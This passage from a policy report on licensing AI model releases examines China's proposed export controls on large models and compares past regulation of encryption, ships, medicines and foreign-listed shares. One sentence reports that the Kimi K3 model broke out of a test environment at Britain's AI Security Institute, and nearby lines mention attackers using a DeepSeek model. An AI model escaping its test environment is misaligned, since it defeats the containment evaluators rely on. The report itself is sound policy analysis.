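A company can also try to avoid a licence by moving abroad. Data centres are the hardest thing to move, because they take years to build and need a great deal of electricity. There are few places to go, since the United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. The November rule also exempts buyers with American headquarters or an American parent from its licence requirement for the five countries, so a US developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore would lose the exemption for its chips there. Key researchers may refuse to emigrate, and investors may dislike the legal uncertainty. If the company kept selling in the markets it left, laws like the EU's would still apply to it.

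A developer can set up a foreign subsidiary, rent a foreign data centre for one training run, or upload a file of weights from an office abroad. A training licence that applied only to computing in the United States would therefore be easy to avoid. Legislators can make avoidance much harder by placing the duty on the parent company, as the chip rule does.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends regulating companies instead of models, though mainly for other reasons. Its example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1 and the smaller o1-mini, which improve by spending more computation on each answer. o1-mini outperformed many leading models at coding and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.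 Training compute is also becoming harder to count. Lawmakers would have to decide, for example, whether to include the compute used to generate artificial training data or rerun a failed stage, and companies could exploit those rules to stay just below the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore apply the rules to any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computing. They expect this to cover five to ten companies in the United States. Regulators could then examine how a company guards its algorithmic secrets or watches for sabotage by employees, which no test of a finished model would reveal. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be, so a legislature could combine their spending threshold with either disclosure requirements or a licence.

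This approach works well for small but powerful models from large American companies, and for training runs moved to a foreign subsidiary if the law counts the whole corporate group. It works less well for foreign competitors. Chinese developers spend much less on computing than the leading American companies, so a spending threshold high enough to exempt American start-ups could also exempt Chinese companies with dangerous models. A law would probably need an additional trigger for foreign developers, based on what a model can do when it enters the market.

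There is better evidence that companies withhold products than that they relocate to avoid AI safety rules. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its next Llama models that could process images in the EU, because European regulation was too unpredictable. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, denied rights in those models to people and companies based in the EU. The main dispute was over privacy law and the use of Europeans' posts for training, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of safety rules. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models also exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Such terms reduce the developer's legal exposure, but they don't stop anyone in those places from obtaining a copy.

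The known relocations have had other motives, as with Manus, a Chinese-founded developer of AI agents that moved to Singapore. Threats to leave are poor evidence of what companies will do. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI had already faced a similar choice on a smaller scale in Italy, where the data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March. OpenAI blocked Italian users, added privacy notices and an age check, and restored the service about four weeks later.

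## What changes when China requires permission too?

The United States can put pressure on Chinese developers only through their chips, cloud providers and customers, but China can require them to get permission before a model leaves the country. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed in Announcement 48 to add advanced AI to the list of technologies that need an export licence. The announcement also orders companies to register exports of the same technologies in the meantime, and only this registration requirement is in force.

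### What the draft would control

China has kept a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export since 2001. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. Recent additions mostly came from industries that China dominates, such as rare earths and magnets. The introduction to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, describes the July 2025 addition of battery technologies as a sign that China is confident of leading the world in them. Some AI technology has been on the list since 2020, when Beijing added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok.

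Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Six of the AI entries would be prohibited and 17 restricted, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

The entry that matters most for licensing covers the "core technology" of a large model, meaning its weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for making training and use more efficient. It applies to any model that reaches 10^26 operations of training compute or 2 trillion parameters, or that ranks in the world's top ten.

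The compute trigger matches the American threshold and currently catches no released Chinese model. The parameter trigger does more. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters since mid-2024: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. One of those is called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which by Alibaba's naming convention means 2.4 trillion parameters with 95 billion active for each token. Using the approximation given earlier, its training would reach 10^26 operations only after

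10^26 / (6 × 9.5 × 10^10) ≈ 1.75 × 10^14 tokens

That is 175 trillion tokens, almost nine times the 20 trillion in the earlier example. A compute threshold alone would therefore miss most large sparse models, while a threshold on total parameters would catch them. Developers can stay under a parameter threshold by building slightly smaller models, though Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

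The top-ten trigger is the vaguest. A note to the draft refers to public rankings by "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms, but the draft names no ranking body. The rankings may concern overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, among other things. ChinaTalk points out that a high position on one narrow measure could be enough, and that the usage measure might cover fairly weak but popular models. Unlike a fixed number of operations, a ranking adjusts as models improve. But Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the rank counts at the time of export, so a dangerous model would no longer be covered once ten better ones existed, unless it met another trigger.

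Separate entries in the draft would prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. A model would escape the restriction if important data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the company met further conditions, such as the model not reproducing the data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) seems to treat important data and the 2 trillion parameters as joint requirements. The two law firms read them as separate grounds, so under their reading the draft would cover considerably more models.

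The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if the technology meets set performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would only restrict exports of AI that helps people find software flaws. It is unclear which category would cover a general-purpose model that can do both. The category matters because the proposed shortcut for open releases applies only to restricted technologies.

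### Publishing is easier than selling

The commerce ministry explained how it would treat open models in answers to journalists, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Technology that is already public, through open release or an academic paper, would be outside the controls. A new open release of a restricted model would need a licence, but an automatic one, which the ministry describes as 即报即出, roughly "file and go". In state media's English version, Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, exports would proceed "upon registration".

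Customers abroad could keep using a restricted model through an app, a website or the developer's programming interface, because the ministry does not count these as exports of the model. Installing the model on a foreign customer's machines would be an export. A Chinese company that runs the model on its own cloud abroad could get the automatic licence.

The Chinese draft nearly reverses the American approach of June. Lutnick's letter treated a foreigner's use of Claude as an export, while American rules do not restrict published weights. The draft claims authority over weights but not over hosted services. Each government has targeted the form in which its own companies mostly supply the world, and in principle the two controls complement each other. But Lutnick withdrew his letter after 18 days, and the Chinese control on published weights would be close to a formality.

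Like American law, the draft is oddly stricter about private sales of model weights than about public release, so it would do more to protect companies' trade secrets than to protect the public from dangerous models. A Chinese developer that sells unpublished weights to one foreign bank would have to wait for officials to decide, while a developer that posts the same weights for anyone to use, including criminals, would only have to file a form.

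The table separates the duty in force from the proposed one, for a model that meets one of the three triggers.

| What the Chinese developer does | In force since 16 October 2026 | Under the draft catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Offers the model through an app or programming interface | Not among the listed cases for registration | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Registration, judging by what DeepSeek and MiniMax did | Automatic licence |
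| Shares weights that are already public | Outside the controls | Outside the controls |
| Licenses unpublished weights to a foreign customer | Registration | Ordinary licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Not expressly listed | Automatic licence possible |
| Sells the technology, or control over it, to a foreign buyer | Registration | Ordinary licence |

### The duty already in force

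Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register with the commerce ministry before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or lets a foreign party take control of it. The ministry can require registration in other cases. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 經濟通, lists what a company files: details of itself and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value.

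The form also asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases and code shared within a corporate group. Companies judge for themselves whether they have to register. No earlier revision of the catalogue came with an interim registration system, and ChinaTalk believes Beijing wants the data so it can decide what to license.

The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns clients not to confuse registration with a licence. Registration is a duty to disclose before exporting, but it gives officials a chance to object. According to an article by 何 on Chinese equipment makers that sell to Europe, the Foreign Trade Law lets the commerce ministry, with the State Council's approval, temporarily ban or restrict a technology that is not in the catalogue. Beijing could therefore stop a particular model much as Lutnick stopped Fable 5, but only before the developer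 published the weights.

The consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and there is no sign that the ministries have adopted a final version. Akin wrote on 20 November that the scope of both the controls and the registration duty was unsettled. Yulchon, a Korean law firm, wrote in *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, that the final scope will follow the comment period. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still called the changes a proposal in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December. But that note describes the consultation in the present tense, so the firm may have written it some weeks earlier, which makes it weak evidence of the draft's status in December.

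### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

The first reported users of the system, DeepSeek and MiniMax, registered quickly. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account belonging to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported their registration on 22 October, six days after the announcement. English and Chinese reports describe the result differently. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) quotes a translation in which the companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which suggests that officials granted permission. The wording in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* is closer to saying that the companies completed the registration formalities and then completed their open release and overseas licensing, which fits a registration system better.

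Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, and Stan had not verified the post. The account was obviously meant to reassure foreign customers and Chinese founders, who were asking whether Beijing had turned against open models. 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), a brief from a Chinese business newspaper, relays the account's argument that the ministry wrote more about what it would leave alone than about what it would control. Even allowing for that purpose, a state outlet that wanted to show the rule restraining anyone would have chosen a different example.

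### Did the draft make Chinese companies more careful?

A month later, in mid-November, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that leading Chinese developers were releasing models with weaker offensive hacking abilities. Tencent had removed some of these abilities from its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba had launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson write that these changes followed the government's proposal. The changes did come later, but the article quotes no company that gives the draft as its reason.

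Major companies heard of the plan before 16 October. The ministry says it consulted them before publishing the draft, and 何 cites reports that regulators were already discussing tiered export controls on advanced models with leading developers in July. Tencent would have struggled to change the training of a large model in a few weeks, but that is no objection, because it had probably known about the plan for longer. Because companies knew early, the month before the announcement and the month after it also don't give a clean comparison.

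Zhipu's conduct suggests that Chinese developers would have taken some precautions anyway. By September, it had reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights. It may have been reacting to the July talks, but it also had reasons of its own. Western governments had tested Chinese models' hacking abilities all summer, and Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. In October, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Companies that want to win foreign customers and avoid American sanctions have good reason to stay out of such reports.

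Alibaba's decision is the weakest evidence that the draft had an effect. The company had also withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its September 2025 flagship, more than a year before Announcement 48. Cloud companies withhold weights so that customers have to pay for their service. The draft does add a slight incentive to withhold weights, since a closed service needs no licence and published weights need at least an automatic one. But if filing a form had been the only obstacle to a release, Alibaba would surely have filed it, as DeepSeek and MiniMax did in October.

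The case is stronger for hacking abilities. Under the draft, they determine whether a model gets the automatic licence or is banned, so a developer that wants to keep publishing has a strong reason to make sure nobody could class its model as a generator of malicious code. Ding and Anderson describe Tencent and Moonshot doing this. The draft was probably one of several causes, and it may have determined how far the companies went.

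If they left hacking material out of the training data, the result is also harder to undo than an ordinary safeguard. Users can quickly train a model to stop refusing requests, but to restore a skill the model never learned, they would have to collect the material and pay for the training. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing such material was a good balance between cost and effectiveness but could not eliminate the risk. How much ability the companies removed is still unknown. AISI or CAISI could test this by running Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same simulated network that Kimi K3 completed in July.

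### Manus, and what moving abroad achieved

Manus is an example of a government pursuing a technology company after it moved abroad. Its Chinese founders launched an AI agent in March 2025 and later moved the headquarters to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy the company. China's commerce ministry examined the deal, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning body, led a security review. The parties had to undo the purchase.

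Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), an unsigned news digest, reports that Manus still had two affiliated companies in Beijing and that the commission found its separation from them incomplete. It says the commission cited both the export catalogue and the rules on foreign investment. ChinaTalk says the reversal rested on investment review, and that the new registration duty "effectively codifies the Manus case", since the duty now covers a foreign party's takeover of Chinese technology. Under the draft, such a deal would need an export licence. If the digest is right, Beijing was already using the catalogue this way and the draft only makes the practice explicit, but ChinaTalk is the more dependable source on this point.

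Either way, the Chinese rule depends on where a company developed the technology, and changing the company's address doesn't alter that. American legislators who worry about developers leaving for Singapore could draft a licence on the same principle. It would go further than a duty on the parent company, because a company that moved its headquarters would still need permission to take with it the models it had built in the United States.

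But Manus was an easy target because it had people and subsidiaries in Beijing, and because its offence was a sale, which takes months, leaves a paper trail and can be reversed. If a company in Singapore had uploaded a model's weights instead, the commission could have punished the staff it could reach but could not have recovered the weights. The principle also gives little guidance on engineers who leave China and use what they know to build a new model elsewhere.

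### What Beijing wants from open models

Commentators had been predicting a Chinese ban on open weights since DeepSeek's success in January 2025. Two months before the draft, Webster (2026) observed in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing clearly had the power to stop releases but had allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. He concluded that officials did not consider those models' risks unacceptable.

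Open releases have brought China substantial benefits. They put Chinese technology into products around the world and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They also help start-ups attract investors and staff while a chip shortage makes it hard for them to serve many users directly. Cheap open models undercut American companies, which Chinese leaders may welcome while Washington restricts China's access to chips.

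President Xi Jinping's July speech in Shanghai called for encouraging "open source and openness" but also demanded that AI remain secure and controllable. Many readers thought the speech settled the question, but Webster thought the government had not yet decided how to balance the two aims. He considered political dissent an unlikely reason for a crackdown, since the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely and the best models need very expensive hardware. He thought hacking that threatened Chinese interests was a more plausible trigger.

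The October draft supports his view fairly well. It keeps the easy path for open releases in general, and its bans include hacking tools that could attack the state's own systems. The commerce ministry says it fears that non-state actors or malicious entities might obtain such tools, whereas Lutnick said in June that he was worried about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

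### Does the largest leak close?

On the optimistic reading, the draft removes the best argument against an American licence. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese. If their developers also need permission, an American authority that holds back a model no longer has to expect a Chinese equivalent on Hugging Face a few months later. Trump's claim that Xi would do nothing to stand in AI's way also becomes harder to defend.

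One reason for scepticism is that the catalogue exists largely to protect industries in which China is ahead, and Announcement 48 includes solar cells and gene therapy as well as AI. ChinaTalk lists the entry on large models among those that seem mainly aimed at protecting intellectual property. Open-weight companies publish the finished model but keep their training data, data-processing methods and training code private. The draft covers much of that private know-how but leaves the published weights unrestricted. The ministry calls the revision routine. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that it was "more than routine maintenance" and showed Beijing asserting itself in industries where it has a growing edge, but even on his account the motive is commercial and strategic and has little to do with preventing misuse.

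ChinaTalk cautions against separating the motives too neatly, because Xi has described the protection of intellectual property as a matter of national security. The effect on leakage depends less on motive than on how long Chinese officials would actually hold a model. The two-date formula from the first section extends easily to this case. C is now the American developer's date, U the Chinese developer's, and V that of the first developer outside both countries. If the authorities hold the models for R(US) and R(CN) months, the public gets the capability at

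min(C + R(US), U + R(CN), V)

Suppose, for illustration, that an American closed model is ready in month 0 (C), a Chinese open-weight model in month 6 (U) and a third country's open-weight model in month 15 (V), and that Washington holds the American model for 12 months. If China grants licences automatically, its review delay, R(CN), is zero and downloadable weights appear in month 6, as they would without a Chinese rule. A four-month Chinese review would move that to month 10. If Beijing held the model for a year, the American closed service would arrive first, in month 12, and downloadable weights would follow in month 15, from the third country. A Chinese licence can therefore make an American one much more effective, and can even change whether a capability first reaches the public as a closed service or as downloadable weights, but only to the extent that it delays Chinese developers.

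The registrations reportedly made in October took less than a week, so present evidence supports the sceptics on general ability. They may turn out to be wrong about hacking, because a prohibited technology gets no automatic licence. Chinese officials have not publicly applied the hacking entry to a general-purpose model before its weights were public. If they did, it would be the first legal barrier to the models that make an American hold so short.

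Chinese licensing would also not stop the leak completely. Mistral, a French company, publishes the weights of many of its models and would not need permission from the US, China or the EU. It has less computing power than the leading American companies, so it might take longer than Chinese developers to match a withheld model, but it would be among the most important sources left once the Chinese route closed. Some of the leak could also come from the United States, if Meta publishes the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as planned. A Chinese official could then reverse the American critics' objection and ask why Moonshot should wait when Meta does not.

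### When two licences would support each other

Two national licences delay a capability only if both apply to it, and their triggers now barely overlap. The main American proposals use a threshold of computing operations, which the Chinese models stay below. The June executive order uses a classified test of hacking ability, while the Chinese draft relies on size, unspecified rankings and performance levels for particular technologies. Developers in Beijing and San Francisco could therefore release equally dangerous models and face quite different duties. A shared set of hacking tests would align the systems more than a shared numerical threshold would, and the governments would not have to agree about anything else.

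Both governments would also have to hold models for a similar length of time. If one takes a week and the other a year, the shorter hold determines when such models become available, so each government has a reason to move quickly whenever it suspects that the other will. Secrecy makes the suspicion worse. Washington does not plan to publish its framework for reviewing models, and Beijing reports successful registrations through a broadcaster's social media account. If the two governments told each other which kinds of model they had delayed, and why, each could see that the other's developers were waiting too.

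In late September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel with Beijing for AI incidents and a bilateral dialogue on the most advanced AI, Axios reported. The incident channel helps after an agent has attacked someone, but it won't slow the spread of weights unless the talks extend to model releases. In its October answers, China's commerce ministry offered to cooperate with other countries against the spread and loss of control of AI, on the basis of "mutual respect".

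The two governments' interests overlap most on criminals' use of hacking tools. A downloadable model that can break into an American power company can probably do the same to a Chinese one, so each government would gain from a restriction on open releases even if the other cheated a little. Their interests overlap much less on sharing powerful models with friendly states. The ministry has promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China initiated, and Washington exempts its own allies from some chip controls. If either government sends weights to a dozen partners, even for good diplomatic reasons, a security lapse by any one of them could leak the weights.

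## How did permission and disclosure rules fare in other fields when firms could go abroad?

China's draft would let developers publish weights after filing a form. The United States adopted a similar rule for encryption software in January 2000, after years of trying to enforce a stricter one. Governments have had comparable problems regulating ships, medicines and foreign companies' shares. In all four fields, firms or customers could go abroad, and the rules worked mainly where the regulated item had to pass a state-controlled checkpoint, such as a port or a pharmacy, before anyone could use it.

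### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War the US government classed almost all encryption as a munition, so an exporter needed a licence that named the product and the customer. Approval could take weeks or months, and software companies that sold through resellers often did not know who their final customers were. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the munitions law did not require officials to consider whether the buyer could get an equivalent product elsewhere.

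In 1992 the National Security Agency, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on faster export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, estimate that a personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from looser rules. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long to break as a 40-bit one.

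No American law restricted the use of strong encryption at home, but the export rules weakened domestic products too. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and maintaining separate domestic and export versions was expensive. Even in 2000, encryption protected only a tiny share of the world's communications, although strong methods had been public since the 1970s. Diffie and Landau attribute this partly to technical and marketing difficulties, but they also argue that the government could still control deployment after failing to control research and publication.

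In practice, that control did not extend to free software. The programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and copies soon circulated abroad. A federal grand jury investigated for over a year, then dropped the case without explanation. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. The government, which claimed power over source code in electronic form but not on paper, did not object.

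Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his encryption code online without a licence. He won in the district court and again in May 1999, when a federal appeals court held that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear Bernstein v. United States. Before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules and persuaded the court that nothing remained to decide. Other federal courts had rejected similar claims, so the case did not settle whether the government could constitutionally require a licence to publish model weights.

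Foreign companies, meanwhile, were selling encryption that American companies could not export. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used strong algorithms. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the controls, paid for part of the survey. The number of products is also a poor guide to sales, and in 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA had found that American software still dominated world markets.

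The German company Brokat is better evidence of commercial damage. It offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and it won half the European internet banking market, according to a 1998 advisory report that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Encryption accounted for at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so American firms also lost sales of the accompanying banking software because of the controls.

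The US government loosened its encryption export rules in stages. In 1998 it let companies export 56-bit products to most countries, but by then many customers wanted 128 bits. From 14 January 2000 companies could export retail products of any key length to most of the world after a single technical review, which officials were supposed to finish within 30 days. Anyone who posted open-source encryption code online only had to notify the Commerce Department, so for that software a disclosure duty had replaced a permission rule. Diffie and Landau doubted that even the notice was much use, since American intelligence agencies presumably watched the web anyway.

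They attribute the US retreat from encryption export controls to the growth of internet commerce, to Vice President Al Gore's need for Silicon Valley's support in his presidential campaign, and to open-source software, which often had no single manufacturer for the government to license. Foreign programmers could add encryption to an operating system that had left the United States without it.

International cooperation also failed. In 1998 the Clinton administration persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls, to review exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. Then evidence emerged that an American-led surveillance network, Echelon, was intercepting commercial communications. European governments had disagreed about encryption, but they now agreed that they needed protection from American eavesdropping. In June 2000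 they ended controls on encryption exports within the European Union and to its close partners, and the United States followed in July. Parallel American and Chinese controls on AI could break down in the same way if either government came to believe that the other was using them to help its spies.

The 2000 rules kept tighter control over equipment for large communications networks and over many sales to foreign governments. Companies that sell such equipment usually configure it and support it afterwards, so officials still knew the seller and the customer. Determined individuals could use strong encryption from the early 1990s despite the controls, but most customers had to wait until companies could build it into ordinary products.

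### Ships

Shipowners can choose which country's safety law a merchant ship must follow by choosing where to register it. Open registries, which critics call flags of convenience, accept foreign-owned ships with minimal nationality requirements, according to *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World*, a summary of UN figures. At the start of 2026, ships registered in Liberia could carry 447 million tons, those in Panama 350 million and those in the Marshall Islands 318 million. Together they made up about 45% of the world fleet's capacity, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). Greek companies own the most capacity of any country's, yet ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* counts only 789 ships under the Greek flag.

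European governments recovered some control by inspecting ships in port. In 1982 maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, the first of several regional inspection agreements. PortEconomics' *Port state control inspections in the EU* traces these agreements to a series of accidents and the public outcry that followed. Inspectors board foreign ships, whatever their flag, and check them against international conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions. They can detain a ship until the owner fixes serious faults, and members can refuse entry to persistent offenders. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections, 688 detentions and 19 bans in 2025.

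The agreement also ranks flags by their results over three years. The ranking starts from a tolerated detention rate of 7% and allows a margin for chance. For a flag with N inspections, the two limits are

0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N))

A flag goes on the White List if its ships are detained fewer times than the lower limit, on the Black List if they are detained more times than the upper limit, and on the Grey List if the number falls between the two. Panama's ships were inspected 5,731 times between 2023 and 2025, which gives limits of 369 and 433. Inspectors detained them 338 times, so Panama is on the White List, along with Liberia and the Marshall Islands. Cameroon performed worst, with 44 of 138 inspections ending in detention. Only ships with White List flags can qualify for the low-risk category, whose ships are inspected less often. A registry that wants to attract shipowners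 therefore has a commercial reason to keep dangerous ships out.

Several studies suggest that port inspections improve ship safety, though not in every respect. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff) analysed 874 repeat inspections from Sweden between 1996 and 2001 and found that reported faults fell by 63% at the next inspection. The true effect on shipping may be smaller, because the owners of the worst ships could have stopped calling at Swedish ports. *Econometric analysis on the effectiveness across port state control regimes* (2007) combined 183,819 inspections with accident records and found a measurable effect on very serious accidents but not on lesser ones.

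The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships now pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping, and so escape regular port inspection. It also warns that false flags and fraudulent certificates are increasing. International sanctions have encouraged the growth of a "shadow fleet" of such ships. Their owners gave up access to some ports when evading the rules became worth more to them than the trade there.

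### Medicines

Advocates of AI licensing most often cite drug approval as a precedent. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, based on evidence that the drug is safe and, since a 1962 amendment, that it works. The requirement also applies to drugs made abroad. Customs officers can stop shipments, and the FDA inspects foreign factories that supply the American market.

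The drug approval requirement works largely because others in the health system have their own reasons to enforce it. Pharmacists can lose their licences for dispensing unapproved drugs, doctors can face malpractice claims for prescribing them, and insurers generally won't pay for them. Most patients also want their drugs to have been tested, so they have little reason to go around the system.

Patients who order directly from a foreign seller skip all of these checks. In the 1970s Americans with cancer travelled to Mexico for laetrile, an ineffective compound made from apricot kernels. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that the approval requirement had no implied exemption for terminally ill patients, but the ruling had no force over clinics in Mexico. In the 1980s people with AIDS formed buyers' clubs to import drugs that the FDA had not approved. The agency responded in 1988 by tolerating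 imports for personal use, usually up to about three months' supply, by patients with serious illnesses and no satisfactory treatment at home.

The internet has since made such orders much easier. By 2025 Americans were buying retatrutide, an experimental weight-loss drug that Eli Lilly was still testing, from online sellers of supposed research chemicals. Purchases that bypass the FDA remain a small share of all medicine purchases. In a national health survey covering 2015 to 2017, about 1.5% of American adults reported buying prescription drugs from abroad to save money. Most were probably looking for cheaper versions of approved medicines, so the survey is a poor guide to how many people take drugs that the FDA has never approved.

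Enforcement is much weaker when buyers want what the state is trying to withhold. Illegally made fentanyl reaches American users in large quantities despite border searches and heavy prison sentences, because neither sellers nor buyers need a pharmacist or an insurer.

### Foreign companies on American exchanges

A foreign company that lists its shares on an American exchange must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish regular reports. This is a disclosure rule because the SEC checks what companies tell investors but does not decide whether a business is good enough to sell shares in. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act made compliance more expensive by requiring executives to certify their companies' accounts and companies to assess their internal financial controls. Critics warned that foreign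 companies would leave American exchanges.

A foreign company could easily take its shares off an American exchange, but at first it generally had to keep reporting to the SEC if 300 or more American residents held them. Even a company that got below that number could have to resume reporting if the number rose again. Under a rule that the SEC adopted in March 2007, a foreign company could stop reporting permanently if less than 5% of its worldwide trading took place in the United States. A company above 5% could leave the exchange, wait a year for its American trading to fall, and then qualify.

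*Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2010) identified 141 foreign companies that voluntarily ended their SEC registration between 2002 and 2008. Of these, 75 used a new rule that made leaving easier, including 28 in June 2007, the month it took effect. Departures then slowed to 18 in 2008 and 13 in 2009 up to mid-December. The financial crisis may have disrupted some plans to leave, but it seems more likely that a limited group of companies had been waiting for the rule.

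There were two competing explanations for why foreign companies gave up their American listings. Sarbanes-Oxley may have made a listing too costly, and if so, the companies it hurt most should have been the most likely to leave. The other explanation was that companies no longer needed the benefits of strict rules. By accepting American disclosure rules, the people who control a company promise investors that they won't divert its money to themselves, which lets the company raise capital more cheaply. Economists call this bonding. Controlling shareholders would accept the constraint while they needed outside money and leave once they didn't.

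Doidge and colleagues compared the leavers with foreign companies that stayed and estimated what affected the chance of leaving in a given year. Companies were less likely to leave if their sales were growing fast or they were raising outside money. On average, the leavers were paying more to shareholders and lenders than they took in. The study measured the harm from Sarbanes-Oxley by each company's share-price reaction to the law's passage, and that reaction did not significantly predict who would leave. Company size did not significantly predict leaving after the 2007 rule either, although compliance costs weigh most heavily on small firms.

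These results favour bonding, but disclosure costs may also have mattered. A share-price reaction measures a law's burden only roughly, because it combines compliance costs with the value investors place on better oversight. Companies that left in 2007 also did so before the internal-controls requirement applied to them, which is consistent with avoiding its cost. Air France, British Airways and Bayer all left, and Doidge and colleagues concede that such companies still have future financing needs. Other researchers, who studied departures before the 2007 rule, disagreed. One team thought the Act had made a listing too expensive for some smaller companies, and another thought insiders were escaping closer scrutiny.

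The study also cannot count companies that considered an American listing after 2002 and decided against it, so it probably understates how many firms the disclosure rules kept away. Disclosure duties can drive firms out, but the companies that left mostly had little use for what the United States offered in return, and they remained subject to disclosure rules at home. American investors could still buy their shares on foreign exchanges, though without the reports the SEC had required.

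### Which of these do copied weights resemble?

In each field the state had a different place to check, and a different group escaped it.

| Field | Checkpoint | Who or what gets past |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Sale by a known company to a known customer | Free source code and foreign products |
| Ships | Calls at member countries' ports | Ships that pass without docking |
| Medicines | Pharmacies, doctors and insurers | Direct orders from foreign sellers |
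| Foreign shares | Listing on an American exchange | Companies that don't need American investors |

Published weights are most like PGP, the encryption software, because people can download and use them without an official's approval. Encryption controls still worked for years because they governed companies' products and did not depend on stopping every copy. A ban on hosting dangerous models could have similarly limited success, helping more against careless use by ordinary businesses than against a few skilled attackers.

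Leading AI models are harder to produce than encryption software. A competent programmer with one computer could write strong encryption from published algorithms, which is why Hoffman and colleagues could find products in so many countries. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of scarce chips, so controlling it would require the cooperation of far fewer governments. PGP also ran on a home computer, whereas most users of the largest open-weight models depend on rented servers, where a state can still intervene.

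Encryption controls also had little left to protect once people abroad had a cipher with a 128-bit key, because that was all the strength they needed and no later American product could offer much more. AI models are still improving, so a government that fails to contain one model may be able to delay the spread of the next. A licence for AI could therefore regain some value with each generation, provided the licensing country's developers remained ahead.

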